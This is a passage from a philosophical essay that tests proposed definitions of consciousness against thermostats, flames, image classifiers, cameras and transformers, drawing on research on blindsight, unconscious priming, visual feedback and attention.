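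Requiring a part that detects the deviation and drives the correction excludes the marble. The thermostat has such a part. It also holds the room near 20 degrees when the weather changes, whereas the broken system's steady temperature drops to 25 when it is −5 outside. A candle flame is more like the broken system. It shrinks in a draught and grows back, but nothing in it measures its height. A forest fire keeps growing until the fuel or air runs out, without settling at a steady size.

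So this stricter sense of responding excludes fire and includes the thermostat. Someone who wants to exclude both must require something else.

### Fire and the definition of life

Biologists have a similar problem with the word "alive". Northern Arizona University's biology lesson *Defining Life* points out that a fire moves, consumes resources, grows and reproduces. Philosophy course notes from the University of Colorado discuss the proposal that a thing is alive if it consumes matter, excretes matter and grows. Fire does all of this, if smoke and ash count as excretion. Seeds and spores can lie dormant for years without doing any of it, so the proposal also excludes things that are alive.

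Adding responsiveness to the list does not exclude fire, because a fire flares up in the wind and spreads along its fuel. Levy's list for cells in *Chemistry Is the Foundation of Life* includes responding to stimuli, but Levy warns that "a rubric is not a definition".

Fire meets such lists because they include growth and reproduction without specifying how these happen. A bacterium builds its own parts and copies its genes, so its offspring resemble it in particular ways. How a fire burns depends on its fuel and air, and it inherits no traits from the match or spark that started it. Biologists can exclude fire by looking at the mechanism because they know a great deal about what goes on inside living things. It would be nice to do the same for consciousness, but researchers still disagree about which mechanism makes a brain conscious.

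The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, whom the psychiatrist Iain McGilchrist quotes, compared flames to animals because nobody can stop either one, inspect its pieces and then start it again. You can do this with a thermostat, even if you leave the pieces in a drawer for a year.

### Something at stake

A thermostat can hold a room at 12 degrees or 20, but its survival doesn't depend on which. The temperature matters to the person who set it. Some philosophers therefore look for goals in systems that must act to keep existing, and one might propose that only such systems can be conscious, because only they have something at stake.

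Mark Bickhard (2016), in *Inter- and En- activism*, explains the difference in terms of energy. An atom remains stable without anything from outside, unless a large enough disturbance breaks it up. A candle flame goes out when its supply of fuel or oxygen ends, but it helps to maintain that supply. It keeps the temperature high enough for burning and vaporises the wax, and its rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. A flame therefore helps to keep itself going, which a thermostat does not, so the proposal again includes fire.

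One might object that a flame doesn't really *act* to preserve itself. *Living systems* notes that nobody says a flame consumes wax because it seeks to preserve its existence. But the criterion can't include "seeks" unless we can define seeking without assuming a mind.

Bickhard contrasts a candle flame with a bacterium. When the candle runs out of wax, the flame has no other process to switch to, whereas the bacterium can switch between two in a way that tends to keep it alive. It keeps swimming while the sugar around it becomes more concentrated, and if the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles and sets off again. Bickhard builds his account of experience on this idea. He holds that a flow of experiencing, along with learning, pleasure and pain, arises in agents that interact with their surroundings, although the different kinds of experience did not all evolve at the same time.

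An engineer could build a gas burner that meets the requirement for alternatives. Many boilers already have a sensor that detects when the flame has gone out and an igniter that relights it. Suppose the flame also charges the battery that powers the sensor, the igniter and the gas valve. The burner then has one process for when the flame is burning and another for when it has gone out, and switching between them keeps it running. Hardly anyone would believe it is conscious.

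Mossio and colleagues have a stricter condition that excludes this burner. They agree that a flame maintains itself and that this gives it a kind of norm, since it must behave in a certain way or cease to exist. But they say that a system's parts have functions only if the system itself produces distinct structures that contribute to its survival in different ways. A cell meets this condition because it makes its own membrane and enzymes, but the burner does not because it didn't make its igniter.

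This condition excludes fire and the simple machines in the five test cases. Mossio and colleagues proposed it to explain biological functions, however, and it is too broad as a criterion of consciousness. Bacteria, oak trees and the cells in your toenail bed all make their own parts. A person in dreamless sleep still repairs tissue, regulates body temperature and breathes, and so meets the condition. If dreamless sleep is unconscious, self-maintenance is not sufficient for consciousness even in humans, the species we are surest is conscious.

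A defender could say that consciousness requires both self-maintenance and something else that stops in dreamless sleep. That may be right, but it needs an argument. The phrase "something at stake" makes the requirement seem more obvious than it is. If it means that the system will stop existing unless it does certain things, a flame has something at stake. If it means that ceasing to exist would matter to the system, we have to know whether the system has a point of view before we can apply the criterion.

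### Causal liability

In *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, Khadangi (2026) tries to explain what makes a system's future its own without requiring the system to be alive. Khadangi proposes that a subject is a continuing physical process that inherits the consequences of its own discriminations, which the paper calls "causal liability".

The theory starts from the futures that a process can still reach. Let *D* be a discrimination that the process makes now, with possible results *d*₁ and *d*₂, and let Ω be the set of future states open to the process. The discrimination makes a difference to the process's own future if

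Ω(*d*₁) ≠ Ω(*d*₂)

when we intervene to fix the result one way or the other. Khadangi says that this is far too weak by itself. A falling stone changes where it can land, and a thermostat changes the temperature that it will later detect.

Khadangi therefore sets four conditions. The process must continue through an unbroken chain of physical causes, although its material can change gradually. It must select between the alternatives itself, even if something outside prompts it. The result must change the conditions under which the same process later discriminates. The consequences must stay within that one causal history, so that a copy cannot take them over.

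Khadangi claims that processes that meet all four conditions are candidates for being subjects of experience. Khadangi also offers a stronger claim as a conjecture, that meeting the conditions is both necessary and sufficient for a minimal form of consciousness.

A flame probably fails, because it does not settle between alternatives. According to Khadangi, a conventional thermostat also fails, because its switching need not change the organisation that produces its later switching, and because someone could replace it with an equivalent unit without interrupting any accumulated history. The second reason is weak. Khadangi says elsewhere that a process can be a subject even if someone could copy or restore it, as long as nobody actually continues it by replacement. The possibility of replacement should therefore not rule out a thermostat that stays on the wall for thirty years.

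The first reason does not apply to the self-adjusting thermostat from the discussion of lasting traces. If the room warms up late one morning, the thermostat starts earlier the next. Yesterday's decision led to a change inside the device, which altered today's decision. The device both makes the comparison and carries the result forward, so it seems to meet all four conditions.

Khadangi might reply that the device does not meet the conditions "robustly", or on the right causal scale, but would then need to explain why without appealing to the device's simplicity. Khadangi accepts that the conjecture predicts minimal experience in any bacterium or engineered controller that robustly meets the conditions, and declines to add a complexity threshold merely to avoid this result. Such experience need not include thought, self-awareness or anything like human suffering.

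The theory also allows several subjects in one body. If two regions of an organism would each still meet the conditions if someone cut the connections between them, they count as two candidate subjects. The network of nerves in the gut might be one such candidate, because it can control digestion without the brain. Khadangi acknowledges that this prediction is risky.

Khadangi's main argument that liability is enough for experience is that experience always belongs to one particular subject, and liability likewise belongs to one particular causal history. The similarity is real, but a scar also belongs to one particular body, and a copy of that body would not have got the scar from the same injury. Khadangi considers a "liability zombie", a system that meets every condition and feels nothing, and concedes that the theory's formal definitions do not rule it out. Khadangi excludes such systems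 only by conjecturing that they do not exist.

Khadangi says the paper's experiments do not settle this either. In 12 trials with four language models, the software saved the state of a running model, ended the process and continued from the saved state in a new one. The new process reproduced the original computation exactly, but under Khadangi's theory it did not continue the same candidate subject, because the physical chain had been broken. The theory can therefore imply different conclusions about two systems with the same computations and outputs, the kind of mismatch that Hoel counts against a theory of consciousness.

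Causal liability gives unexpected results for someone who wants a definition that excludes simple machines. It seems to include the self-adjusting thermostat. A doorbell camera that raises its motion threshold whenever it has sent too many alerts would qualify for the same reason, since each alert helps determine what triggers the next one. But causal liability excludes a chatbot, however well it talks, if other software stores its memories, restarts it for each reply and leaves its internal numbers fixed.

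## Interpreting what is perceived

A cheap doorbell camera sends the same alert for a burglar as for a cat because its software detects only motion. A person at the window would see which it was. Perhaps a conscious being has to interpret what it perceives as well as respond to it.

A definition of consciousness could require either of two kinds of interpretation, which are easy to confuse. You interpret the light that reaches your eyes when you recognise a friend's face, and you interpret your own state when you notice that you are seeing the face and not just imagining it. Image classifiers already do something like recognising the face, and adding a record of what the machine itself is doing takes little engineering.

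### From pixels to a label

A typical image classifier takes in about 150,000 numbers for each picture, but a classifier for four-pixel pictures works on the same principle. Each pixel's brightness runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. In one such picture, the top row has the values 0.9 and 0.2, and the bottom row has 0.8 and 0.1. The left column is bright, so a person would say that the picture shows a vertical line. The classifier must label the line "vertical" or "horizontal", whichever column or row it is in.

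Its first layer computes four numbers. For the left column, it adds the two left pixels and subtracts the two right ones, which gives 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. The right column gives −1.4, and the program replaces negative results with 0. In the same way, the top row gives 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2 and the bottom row gives 0.

The second layer adds the two column numbers and doubles the result, so "vertical" scores 2.8. The row numbers give "horizontal" a score of 0.4. A last step turns the scores into probabilities:

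P(vertical) = e²·⁸ / (e²·⁸ + e⁰·⁴) ≈ 0.92

That leaves 0.08 for "horizontal". The intermediate layer is necessary. No single weighted sum of the four pixels could separate the two labels, because a left line and a right line together light up the same pixels as a top line and a bottom line.

These coefficients are simple enough to choose by hand. A real classifier starts with random ones. After each batch of labelled pictures, the training program shifts every coefficient slightly in the direction that would have made the correct labels more probable.

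If interpreting means sorting inputs into categories, the four-pixel program interprets its picture. But it does so with a few additions and subtractions, and hardly anyone would think that makes it conscious. A large classifier does more arithmetic of much the same kind.

### Lamme's camera

One could object that real interpretation is richer than choosing between two labels. In *The Crack of Dawn*, the neuroscientist Victor Lamme describes a camera that puts a frame around a face, writes the person's name below it and waits until everybody smiles before taking the picture. Connected to a computer, it can also detect emotions and read handwriting. Lamme holds that the camera still does not see, though he admits in a footnote that this is an assumption. He adds that people who reject it easily slide into panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere.

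To find out what the camera lacks, Lamme compares cases that he thinks nearly everyone will agree on. An awake person who describes a face in detail is having a visual experience. Someone under anaesthesia is not, and neither is someone shown a picture that another image masks so quickly that they cannot tell whether it was there. Any processing that the brain does in all these cases is not what makes vision conscious, and Lamme concludes that this rules out sorting things into categories.

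### Blindsight and hidden numbers

Some people with damage to the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes, say they see nothing in part of their visual field. Researchers present something there and ask them to guess whether it is a square or a circle, red or green, moving up or down. According to Lamme, these patients guess correctly much more often than chance, an ability known as blindsight.

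Monkeys with similar damage on one side behave in much the same way. They respond correctly to targets on either side when they have to choose a location, but when they can also indicate that there was no target, they respond only to those on the intact side.

The philosopher Ian Phillips has argued that people with blindsight have faint, degraded experiences and are cautious about reporting them. The monkeys' behaviour does not rule this out, since a cautious monkey with a very faint experience might also indicate that there was no target.

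Experiments with healthy people face a similar problem. In a 1998 study, Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues asked people to press one button if a number was larger than 5 and another if it was smaller. Just before each number appeared, another number flashed up, masked by random letters shown before and after it. People answered faster when the hidden number was on the same side of 5 as the visible one. According to *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes*, Dehaene's team concluded that people unconsciously applied their instructions to the hidden number too.

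In *Number processing outside awareness?* (2021), Zerweck, Kao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 18 people, who each did 256 trials of each task. The hidden number appeared for 42 milliseconds. People were 11.3 milliseconds faster on average when the two numbers matched in this way, so the effect is real. But when asked directly about the hidden number, they were right 54.1 per cent of the time, which is significantly better than guessing. Dehaene's participants had scored 56 and 54 per cent in two such tests. Those scores did not differ significantly from chance, but with only six or seven people per test, the tests could easily have missed some awareness.

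Zerweck and colleagues also object to comparing a clear average effect with a poor score on individual trials. For example, newborn boys weigh about 100 grams more than girls on average, and the difference is unmistakable with 3,000 of each. But if you guessed each baby's sex from its weight, you would be right only about 55 per cent of the time. Zerweck and colleagues used each person's reaction times in the same way, guessing that the numbers matched on the faster half of the trials. These guesses were right 55.3 per cent of the time, which was statistically no better than people's own answers about the hidden number. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that the brain extracted more about the number than the person could consciously report.

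The 54.1 per cent doesn't necessarily show awareness. People can do better than chance on stimuli they rate as invisible, and Micher, Mazenko and Lamy (2024), in *Unconscious Processing Contaminates Objective Measures of Conscious Perception*, argue that unconscious processing improves their guesses. In their experiment, hidden stimuli that people rated as invisible affected only fast responses, whereas consciously seen ones also affected slow responses. This difference suggests that people who said they saw nothing were not simply being cautious.

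Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for unconscious priming using a Bayesian single-subject approach*, trained six people thoroughly and gave each more than 3,000 trials per task. In three of the six, a hidden arrow influenced responses to a later arrow more than that person's direct answers about the hidden arrow could explain, though only when the delay was short. This is better evidence for unconscious processing, but distinguishing left from right requires much less interpretation than understanding a number.

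The brain also seems limited in what it can interpret this way. In an experiment in *Object relations are processed with, but not without, awareness*, people judged whether two visible objects were related after a hidden pair of objects had appeared. They took 1,415 milliseconds on average when both pairs were related or both were unrelated, and 1,414 when only one pair was related.

There is reasonable evidence that the brain can sort simple things into categories without awareness, but weaker evidence that it can understand meanings without awareness. The evidence on sorting is enough to cast doubt on a definition of consciousness that requires only sorting. Someone who thinks consciousness requires a richer kind of interpretation still has to explain how it differs from sorting.

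### Feedback between stages

Lamme argues that the human visual system combines features by sending signals back and forth between its stages. When we see a friend's face, we see its colour, shape, identity and expression as belonging to one thing. A neuron that responds to faces signals only that there is a face, whatever its colour or expression. According to Lamme, this kind of sorting happens in a single forward sweep through the visual areas, lasting about a tenth of a second or less. The four-pixel classifier also sends signals only forwards.

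Lamme's main example is a picture covered in short slanted lines. The lines in a central square slant one way and the lines around it slant the other way, so people see a square on a background. A neuron in a monkey's primary visual cortex responds only to a small patch of the picture, and an identical patch can be part of the square in one picture and part of the background in another. For about 100 milliseconds the neuron responds equally in the two cases. Then it responds more strongly if the patch belongs to the square, so information from elsewhere in the picture must have reached it.

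When researchers removed several higher visual areas from a monkey's brain, neurons still responded more strongly along the edges of the square, but the extra response inside it disappeared. Lamme infers that this extra response depends on feedback from those areas. The extra response also disappeared under anaesthesia, although the neurons still distinguished one slant from another. In awake monkeys, it was absent when they failed to report a square that was there.

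A 2012 study of people found something similar. Lamme and his colleagues showed each eye a face made of slanted lines. When the lines in the two images slanted in opposite directions, the images cancelled out and people saw no face. A brain area specialised for faces still responded differently to these unseen faces than to other objects. But only visible faces produced strong interactions between that area and earlier visual areas.

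These results are good evidence that feedback accompanies conscious vision, but weaker evidence that it produces consciousness, since seeing a face might itself lead to more feedback. The anaesthesia results also need some caution. According to the review *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, neither lack of movement during an operation nor lack of memories afterwards shows that the patient experienced nothing.

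*Consciously detecting and recognizing a past visual word after its sensory trace* (Rimsky Robert, Lisi and colleagues, 2026) challenges Lamme's view more directly. The experimenters flashed a written word for 12 to 48 milliseconds and then masked it. About a fifth of a second later, people heard a spoken word. If the written word was "hedgehog", they might hear "porcupine" or an unrelated word. Hearing a related word helped people detect the written word and say which one it was, but it did not help them report whether the word was in capitals or where on the screen it had appeared.

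Rimsky Robert and colleagues take this to show that the word's meaning can reach awareness after the mask has disrupted the feedback that would have built up the word's visual form. That fits global workspace theory. Lamme could reply that the spoken word may have set off feedback among areas that deal with meaning. This would preserve the link between feedback and consciousness, but the feedback would no longer have to build a picture.

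It is also unclear whether feedback would exclude machines. Suppose Ann and Bob are in front of Lamme's camera and only Ann is smiling. The software can connect the smile with Ann's name without feedback by cutting out each face and running both the naming program and the smile detector on the same cut-out. So if binding just means assigning features to the right object, the camera already does it.

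If feedback itself matters, engineers can build that too. Lamme reports that researchers had modelled the effect with the slanted lines in 2002, using a network of simulated neurons in three visual areas with feedback between them. Hardly anyone thinks the simulation saw a square, and even two neurons that excite each other form a feedback loop. Lamme avoids this objection because he says only that conscious representations *depend* on feedback that extends far enough through the brain and over time, without specifying how far is enough. He therefore identifies something a plain forward classifier may lack, but not what would be sufficient for consciousness.

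Another difference, Lamme said in a 2014 talk, is that a camera does not learn from the images it takes (Cognitive Neuroscience Society, *Why Do People, But Not Cameras, Consciously See?*, 2014). That was true of most cameras, but the self-adjusting thermostat, which is much simpler than a camera, learns from its mistakes.

### Whose interpretation is it?

Someone might object that a classifier does not interpret anything, because its labels mean something only to the people who use it. The four-pixel program produces two numbers, and a person decided to call one of them "vertical". Renaming the labels "cat" and "dog" would not change the arithmetic.

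This objection resembles the philosopher John Searle's 1980 "Chinese room" argument. Searle imagined sitting in a room and using a rule book to answer Chinese messages with Chinese symbols. People outside might think someone in the room understood Chinese, but he would understand none of it. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand anything merely by running a program, because it too only manipulates symbols according to rules. Philosophers call the ability of a mental state to be about something "intentionality".

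In *Drinking from the firehose of experience*, Kuipers (2008) replies that people face the same problem. We are all "born locked inside our own skulls" and receive only coded signals from our nerves. If we can still come to think about apples and chairs, a robot might be able to as well. Kuipers proposes that it could learn a model of the things that cause its sensor readings, use the model to make predictions, and correct it when the predictions fail. The robot's symbols would then refer to things in its own model, and they would be useful only if the model matched the world well enough.

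Kuipers had already tried part of this with David Pierce in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors* (1997), which simulated a robot in a 6 by 4 metre room. The learning program received 29 numbers from the robot and could send it two, but had no information about what any of them meant. Of the 29, 24 came from a ring of distance sensors, one of which was broken and always gave 0.2. The others came from a battery gauge and a four-part compass. The two outgoing numbers controlled the robot's left and right treads.

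The program began by sending random commands, each for one second, for five minutes. This gave it 3,000 sets of readings. It then calculated how much each pair of sensors *i* and *j* differed on average over the *n* readings:

*d*ᵢⱼ = (1/*n*) Σ |*x*ᵢ(*t*) − *x*ⱼ(*t*)|

If one sensor reads 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 at three successive moments, and another reads 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, their average difference is about 0.07. Neighbouring distance sensors usually point at the same wall, so they differ little. The program also compared how often each sensor gave each value, and counted two sensors as similar only if they passed both tests. Sensors on opposite sides of the ring often differ a lot, so the program put sensors in the same group if a chain of similar ones connected them. This produced one group of exactly the 23 working distance sensors. The broken sensor, the battery gauge and the four compass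 readings each remained ungrouped.

The program then placed the 23 sensors as points in space so that the distances between the points matched the average differences as closely as possible. Two dimensions were enough for a good fit. The points formed a ring, with a gap where the broken sensor should have been.

The program then measured how patterns of readings moved around this ring, and so learned which commands turned the robot and which drove it forward. Next it learned to follow paths and return to particular places, and it could represent the room as a set of places and the actions that led between them. The first steps also worked with a simulated camera that moved over a photograph of the Oregon coast. The program worked out from unlabelled light readings alone that the camera's 25 sensors formed a five-by-five grid.

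The experiment's sensors had no noise, nothing in the room moved except the robot, and the researchers supplied the statistical methods. *Learning from Uninterpreted Experience in the SSH*, by Kuipers, Beeson and colleagues, later called it a solution to "a very restricted version" of the problem. Still, it answers the simplest form of the objection. You can rename the robot's symbol for a place without changing what it stands for, because the robot uses the symbol to get there. If the map is wrong, the robot ends up somewhere else, whatever its users think the symbol means.

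Searle would not have been persuaded. In 1980 he had already discussed putting the Chinese room inside a robot, so that some of the symbols would come from a camera and others would move the robot's arms. He argued that the person in the room would still understand nothing. Kuipers can answer that no single neuron understands anything either, so we should ask whether the whole system does.

Even if Kuipers is right about meaning, it doesn't follow that the robot is conscious. Its symbols may refer to places in the room, but few people would conclude that there is something it is like to be a program that compares 29 numbers. Kuipers doesn't claim this either. Learning one's own symbols is only part of his definition of consciousness, and he says he has not explained why experience feels like anything.

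### A camera that records its own state

According to higher-order theory, consciousness depends on representing one's own state. An example is representing that one sees a face, which is different from recognising the face. In a well-known version by the philosopher David Rosenthal, this representation is a thought.

The theory gives a simple account of blindsight. The patient guesses correctly because the brain represents a square, but the patient has no thought of the form "I am seeing a square". The theory also avoids James's objection to the idea that one must always be aware of one's own thinking. In Rosenthal's version, the higher-order thought is usually unconscious. It would become conscious only if there were a third thought about it, so the theory does not need an endless series of thoughts.

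In *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument*, the philosopher Henry Shevlin tests this theory with a simple machine. A video camera feeds a processing unit, which builds a model of the surroundings. An engineer adds a monitoring unit with a set of symbols for the processing unit's states. The monitor might record that "System S" is in "Visual Processing State V". The machine now represents its surroundings and represents itself as doing so. Many ordinary cameras already come fairly close to this, since they store with each picture where they focused and whether they found a face.

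A higher-order theorist can reply that the machine's records are not thoughts, and that its visual states are not mental states either. That seems plausible, but as Shevlin points out, we then need to know what makes something a thought. Once someone explains this, an engineer might be able to build a simple machine that meets the new conditions too.

Perhaps a record is a thought only if the system uses it. The focus information in a photo file may go unused until a person looks at it. But a camera can also use such information. If the monitor records that the processing unit is in a "blurred" state, the camera can refocus and ignore any faces it found while in that state.

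Thoughts also have parts that can combine in new ways. Someone who can think "I see a face" can usually also think "she sees a face" or "I saw a face yesterday". A database can do this on a small scale. If each record has separate entries for the system, the state and the time, the same symbols can describe what another camera is recording now or what this one recorded yesterday. A few rules would let the database infer, for example, that neither camera's reports are reliable in the dark.

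Someone might also require that the records mean something to the machine itself. The Pierce and Kuipers experiment suggests that a machine could learn at least some of its symbols without anyone telling it what they stand for. Rosenthal also requires that a person's higher-order thought not seem to them to result from observing or reasoning about themselves. The monitor has a direct connection to the processing unit, so it does not have to infer the unit's state. But if "seem" means that things must feel a certain way to the machine, the definition becomes circular again.

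A machine with all these features would be more complicated than Shevlin's, but a competent programmer could still build a small version. A theorist could demand much more, such as a general understanding of what minds are. This would exclude the machine but probably also newborn babies, who seem to feel pain but presumably lack that understanding. Relaxing the requirement to include babies makes it harder to exclude the machine. So the reply that records are not thoughts may be correct, but it does not yet give us a usable test.

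The theory has an even stranger consequence if the higher-order thought can be wrong. Suppose someone disconnects the lens and the processing unit, and a fault makes the monitor keep recording that the system is seeing a face. Rosenthal accepts that a person with a higher-order thought but no matching visual state would still seem to see something. If the monitor's records counted as thoughts, the machine should also seem to see a face, even without a camera.

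The computer scientist Drew McDermott's *A Computational Theory of Consciousness* describes a machine that makes much more use of its representation of itself. His imaginary robot is searching a burning building for a baby. Its model of the world includes a symbol, R, for the robot itself. The model predicts that R will be destroyed if it stays, so the robot has a goal of leaving, but for now the search takes priority. Meanwhile, the robot keeps using computing time on reports from its heat sensors, because it has to keep checking whether to give up and leave.

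The robot classifies this state as one to avoid and has no further reason for doing so. If another robot asked why it didn't want to be destroyed, it would have no answer. McDermott argues that such chains of reasons must end somewhere, and that the robot's perception of the fire has "something like a quale of unpleasantness".

This is more like pain than a line in a log file, because it competes with the robot's other goals and is hard to ignore. But a smoke alarm is also hard to ignore, and a computer's operating system can interrupt other programs when the processor overheats, without needing any further reason, and keep a record of its own temperature. McDermott's robot does far more with the information, since it predicts its own future and weighs its survival against the baby's. He believes that human consciousness consists of such processes, but admits that he does not yet have evidence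 strong enough to outweigh our intuition that something is missing.

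## Attention

McDermott's robot has to divide its computing time between its heat sensors and its search. A smoke alarm never has to choose what to monitor, because it monitors only one thing. Perhaps simple machines lack this kind of choice. Our initial definition also requires such a choice, since under it a conscious being attends to parts of its stream of experience.

Attention here means selecting some of the available information for further processing at the expense of the rest. Koch and Tsuchiya (2007) explain in *Attention and consciousness* that brains have to do this because the roughly one million nerve fibres leaving each eye carry about a megabyte of data a second, too much to process in full. Psychologists call attention bottom-up when something stands out by itself, such as a flickering light, and top-down when a task guides the selection, as when you search a messy room for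 your keys. Attention differs from alertness, since you can be wide awake without concentrating on anything in particular.

An autofocus camera selects in this sense. Suppose its software finds two faces and scores each by its width in pixels minus half its distance from the centre. A face 200 pixels wide and 100 pixels from the centre scores 150, and a face 120 pixels wide in the centre scores 120. The camera focuses on the larger face and loses detail in the other, which blurs. If the user taps the smaller face, the camera follows that one instead, much as a task can override what stands out. A video-call program that enlarges whoever is speaking loudest does even less, because it only finds the largest of a few numbers.

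### Attention in a transformer

The word "attention" also has a technical meaning in AI. It refers to an operation in the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots and many image classifiers:

attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*

The network processes a set of items, such as the words in a sentence or the patches of a picture. From each item it computes three lists of numbers, using coefficients that it learned in training. The query represents the kind of information that is relevant to the item, the key represents the kind the item contains, and the value is the information the item passes on. *Q*, *K* and *V* are tables of all the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the number of entries in each key.

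To process "bank" in the phrase "the river bank", the network compares the query for "bank" with the key of every word. If *d* is 4, the query might be (2, 0, 2, 0). The network multiplies the matching entries of the query and key, adds up the products and divides by √4, which is 2. For "river", this gives (2 + 0 + 2 + 0)/2 = 2. Softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, just as the last step of the four-pixel classifier turned its scores into probabilities.

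| Word | Key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| bank | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | (5, 5) |

Suppose the first number in each value has to do with water and the second with money. (In a real network, single numbers rarely have such a clear meaning.) The value for "bank" by itself is (5, 5). The weighted average of the three values is about (7.9, 1.2), so the network now represents "bank" as having much more to do with water than with money.

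The words compete for weight. Without "river" in the phrase, "bank" would have a weight of 0.73 instead of 0.24. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) say in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* that transformer attention and human attention share this competition. In both, some features influence later processing, and so behaviour, more than others. They add that the mechanisms may be very different.

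A transformer computes a score even for words to which it then gives almost no weight, so, unlike human attention, its selection does not save work. If every word in a 1,000-word text can attend to every other, the operation needs about a million scores. The transformer also has no single focus, because every word has its own set of weights and a network usually runs several copies of the operation in parallel. People need time to direct their attention and can then hold it on one thing for a while, whereas the transformer computes all these weights in one step.

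Engineers can build some of the missing features. *Modeling attention and binding in the brain through bidirectional recurrent gating* describes a network that, like people, had more trouble detecting a change in the tilt of one patch when more patches were on the screen. An autofocus camera is closer to us than a transformer is in this respect, because it can focus at only one distance at a time, needs a moment to shift, and then follows one face while the others blur.

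A defender of the definition could answer that neither machine really attends. Mole (2014), in *Attention to Unseen Objects*, describes a view he once found natural, on which paying attention means bringing some of the things you are conscious of into the foreground. You could not then attend to something without being conscious of it. This would exclude the camera, but it would also make the definition circular again. Mole gave up the view because of experiments in which people seem to attend to things they do not see.

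### Attending to the unseen

Some of these experiments involved a man known as GY, who has blindsight. Kentridge, Heywood and Weiskrantz (2004), in *Spatial attention speeds discrimination without awareness in blindsight*, presented objects in the blind part of his visual field and asked him which way they were tilted. GY answered faster when a cue had directed him to where the object would appear, and he was no less accurate, so he was not just trading accuracy for speed. Koch and Tsuchiya note that cues worked even when they too appeared in his blind field.

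If Phillips is right that people with blindsight have faint experiences, GY is not an example of attention without awareness. Mole objected in 2008 on different grounds, arguing that GY may have attended to a place without attending to the object in it, just as you can attend to a patch of wall that contains a mark too small to see. In that case, the place is the only thing he might have attended to without being conscious of it.

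Kentridge, Nijboer and Heywood, in *Attended but unseen*, looked for the same effect in four people with normal vision. The participants pressed a button to report whether a ring was red or green. Just before each ring, a small disc appeared where the hole in the ring would be. The ring masked the disc, so participants did not see it, but they tended to respond faster when the disc and ring were the same colour.

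On the critical trials, a red disc and a green disc appeared, one above the centre of the screen and one below, and a ring followed each disc. Both rings were the same colour. Before the rings appeared, an arrow directed attention to one of the two places. All four people responded faster when the arrow had pointed to the disc that matched the rings. Since the rings were identical, the arrow could make this difference only by changing how the brain processed the hidden discs.

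Afterwards, none of the four reported seeing a disc, and they were astonished when the experimenters replayed the sequence at a tenth of the speed. They then did 1,400 trials each, saying which of two sequences contained discs. Nobody did significantly better than chance. This test is much more sensitive than those Dehaene's team used, since with 1,400 trials even a person who was right 54 per cent of the time would usually have been detected. Its main weakness is that it had only four participants.

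The experiment that changed Mole's mind deals with the difference between attending to a place and attending to an object. It builds on a 1994 study in which people looked at two visible rectangles, side by side. A flash at one end of a rectangle made them quicker to respond to a target at its other end than to a target equally far away in the other rectangle. So the flash drew attention to the whole object, not only to the area around the flash.

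In 2013 Liam Norman, Heywood and Kentridge repeated this with rectangles that nobody could see. They filled the screen with small striped patches, vertical inside the rectangles and horizontal outside, or the other way round. Every 30 milliseconds all the patches switched direction, which made the screen look like a uniform shimmer. When people had to guess whether there were any rectangles, they did no better than chance. But when a white disc flashed on the screen, how quickly they named the colour of a second disc depended on whether the two discs were in the same hidden rectangle. Mole concludes that people can attend to an object without being conscious of it.

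Invisible pictures can also draw attention. To hide a picture, researchers show it to one eye while the other eye sees constantly changing noise. *Gender Difference of Unconscious Attentional Bias in High Trait Anxiety Individuals* describes a version in which the picture stays up for 800 milliseconds and people see only the noise. In 2006 Yi Jiang and colleagues hid erotic pictures this way from 40 men and women. According to Live Science, people then judged the tilt of a small pattern more accurately if it appeared where an erotic picture had been. Koch and Tsuchiya add that, among heterosexuals, this happened only with nudes of the opposite sex. The brain must therefore have processed quite a lot of the picture before directing attention to it.

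Not every study finds that attention affects what people cannot see. Kentridge and colleagues acknowledge that Ryota Kanai and others found an effect when people attended to a feature, such as a particular tilt, but not when they attended to a place. *Pupillary responses to invisible brightness escape from attentional modulation* reports that directing attention to a hidden bright or dark patch did not change how the pupil responded to it. In one experiment, five people could see the supposedly hidden patch and were right 73 per cent of the time on average. The researchers excluded them and kept the 12 who scored close to chance. Such exclusions are common, but the tests are noisy, so some people who score near 50 per cent may have seen a little and been unlucky.

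Together, the experiments make it likely that you can attend to something without being conscious of it. They provide less evidence about whether a creature that is not conscious of anything could attend, because GY and the volunteers were awake and having other experiences. So someone could still maintain that only conscious creatures attend, and that the camera does not. But they would need a reason other than consciousness itself to deny that the camera's selection is attention, and the experiments have removed the most natural one, that we experience everything we attend to.

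### Experience outside the focus

Suppose you are deep in conversation when you notice a pneumatic drill outside and realise it has been going for some time. Block, who uses this example, thinks you were experiencing the noise all along. If so, there can be experience with little or no attention, and a definition that requires attention leaves out some conscious states. It is hard to be sure, because you may only have started to hear the drill when you noticed it, and filled in the rest from memory.

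Koch and Tsuchiya rely on experiments in which people do two tasks at once. A task at the centre of the screen, such as deciding whether several letters are all the same, keeps their attention busy while a picture flashes up to one side. People can say whether the picture contains an animal about as well as when that is their only task. They can also tell a man's face from a woman's. But they cannot tell a disc that is red on the left and green on the right from its mirror image, or a rotated L from a rotated T, although these distinctions take far less computation.

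Koch and Tsuchiya argue that people classify the animals consciously, unlike in blindsight, because participants are often confident of their answers and say they see the pictures, though indistinctly. They also point out that people can take in the gist of a scene shown for only 30 milliseconds, which is too brief for top-down attention to do much.

In 2011 Michael Cohen, George Alvarez and Ken Nakayama argued that the central tasks in such studies had not been hard enough to use up people's attention. When they gave people more demanding tasks, such as keeping track of several moving discs, many failed to notice a photograph of a scene that appeared behind the discs. People also became worse at classifying scenes while doing a sufficiently demanding task. The earlier results show that recognising an animal needs less attention than telling the two discs apart, but not that it needs none,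 and Koch and Tsuchiya themselves speak only of the "near absence" of attention.

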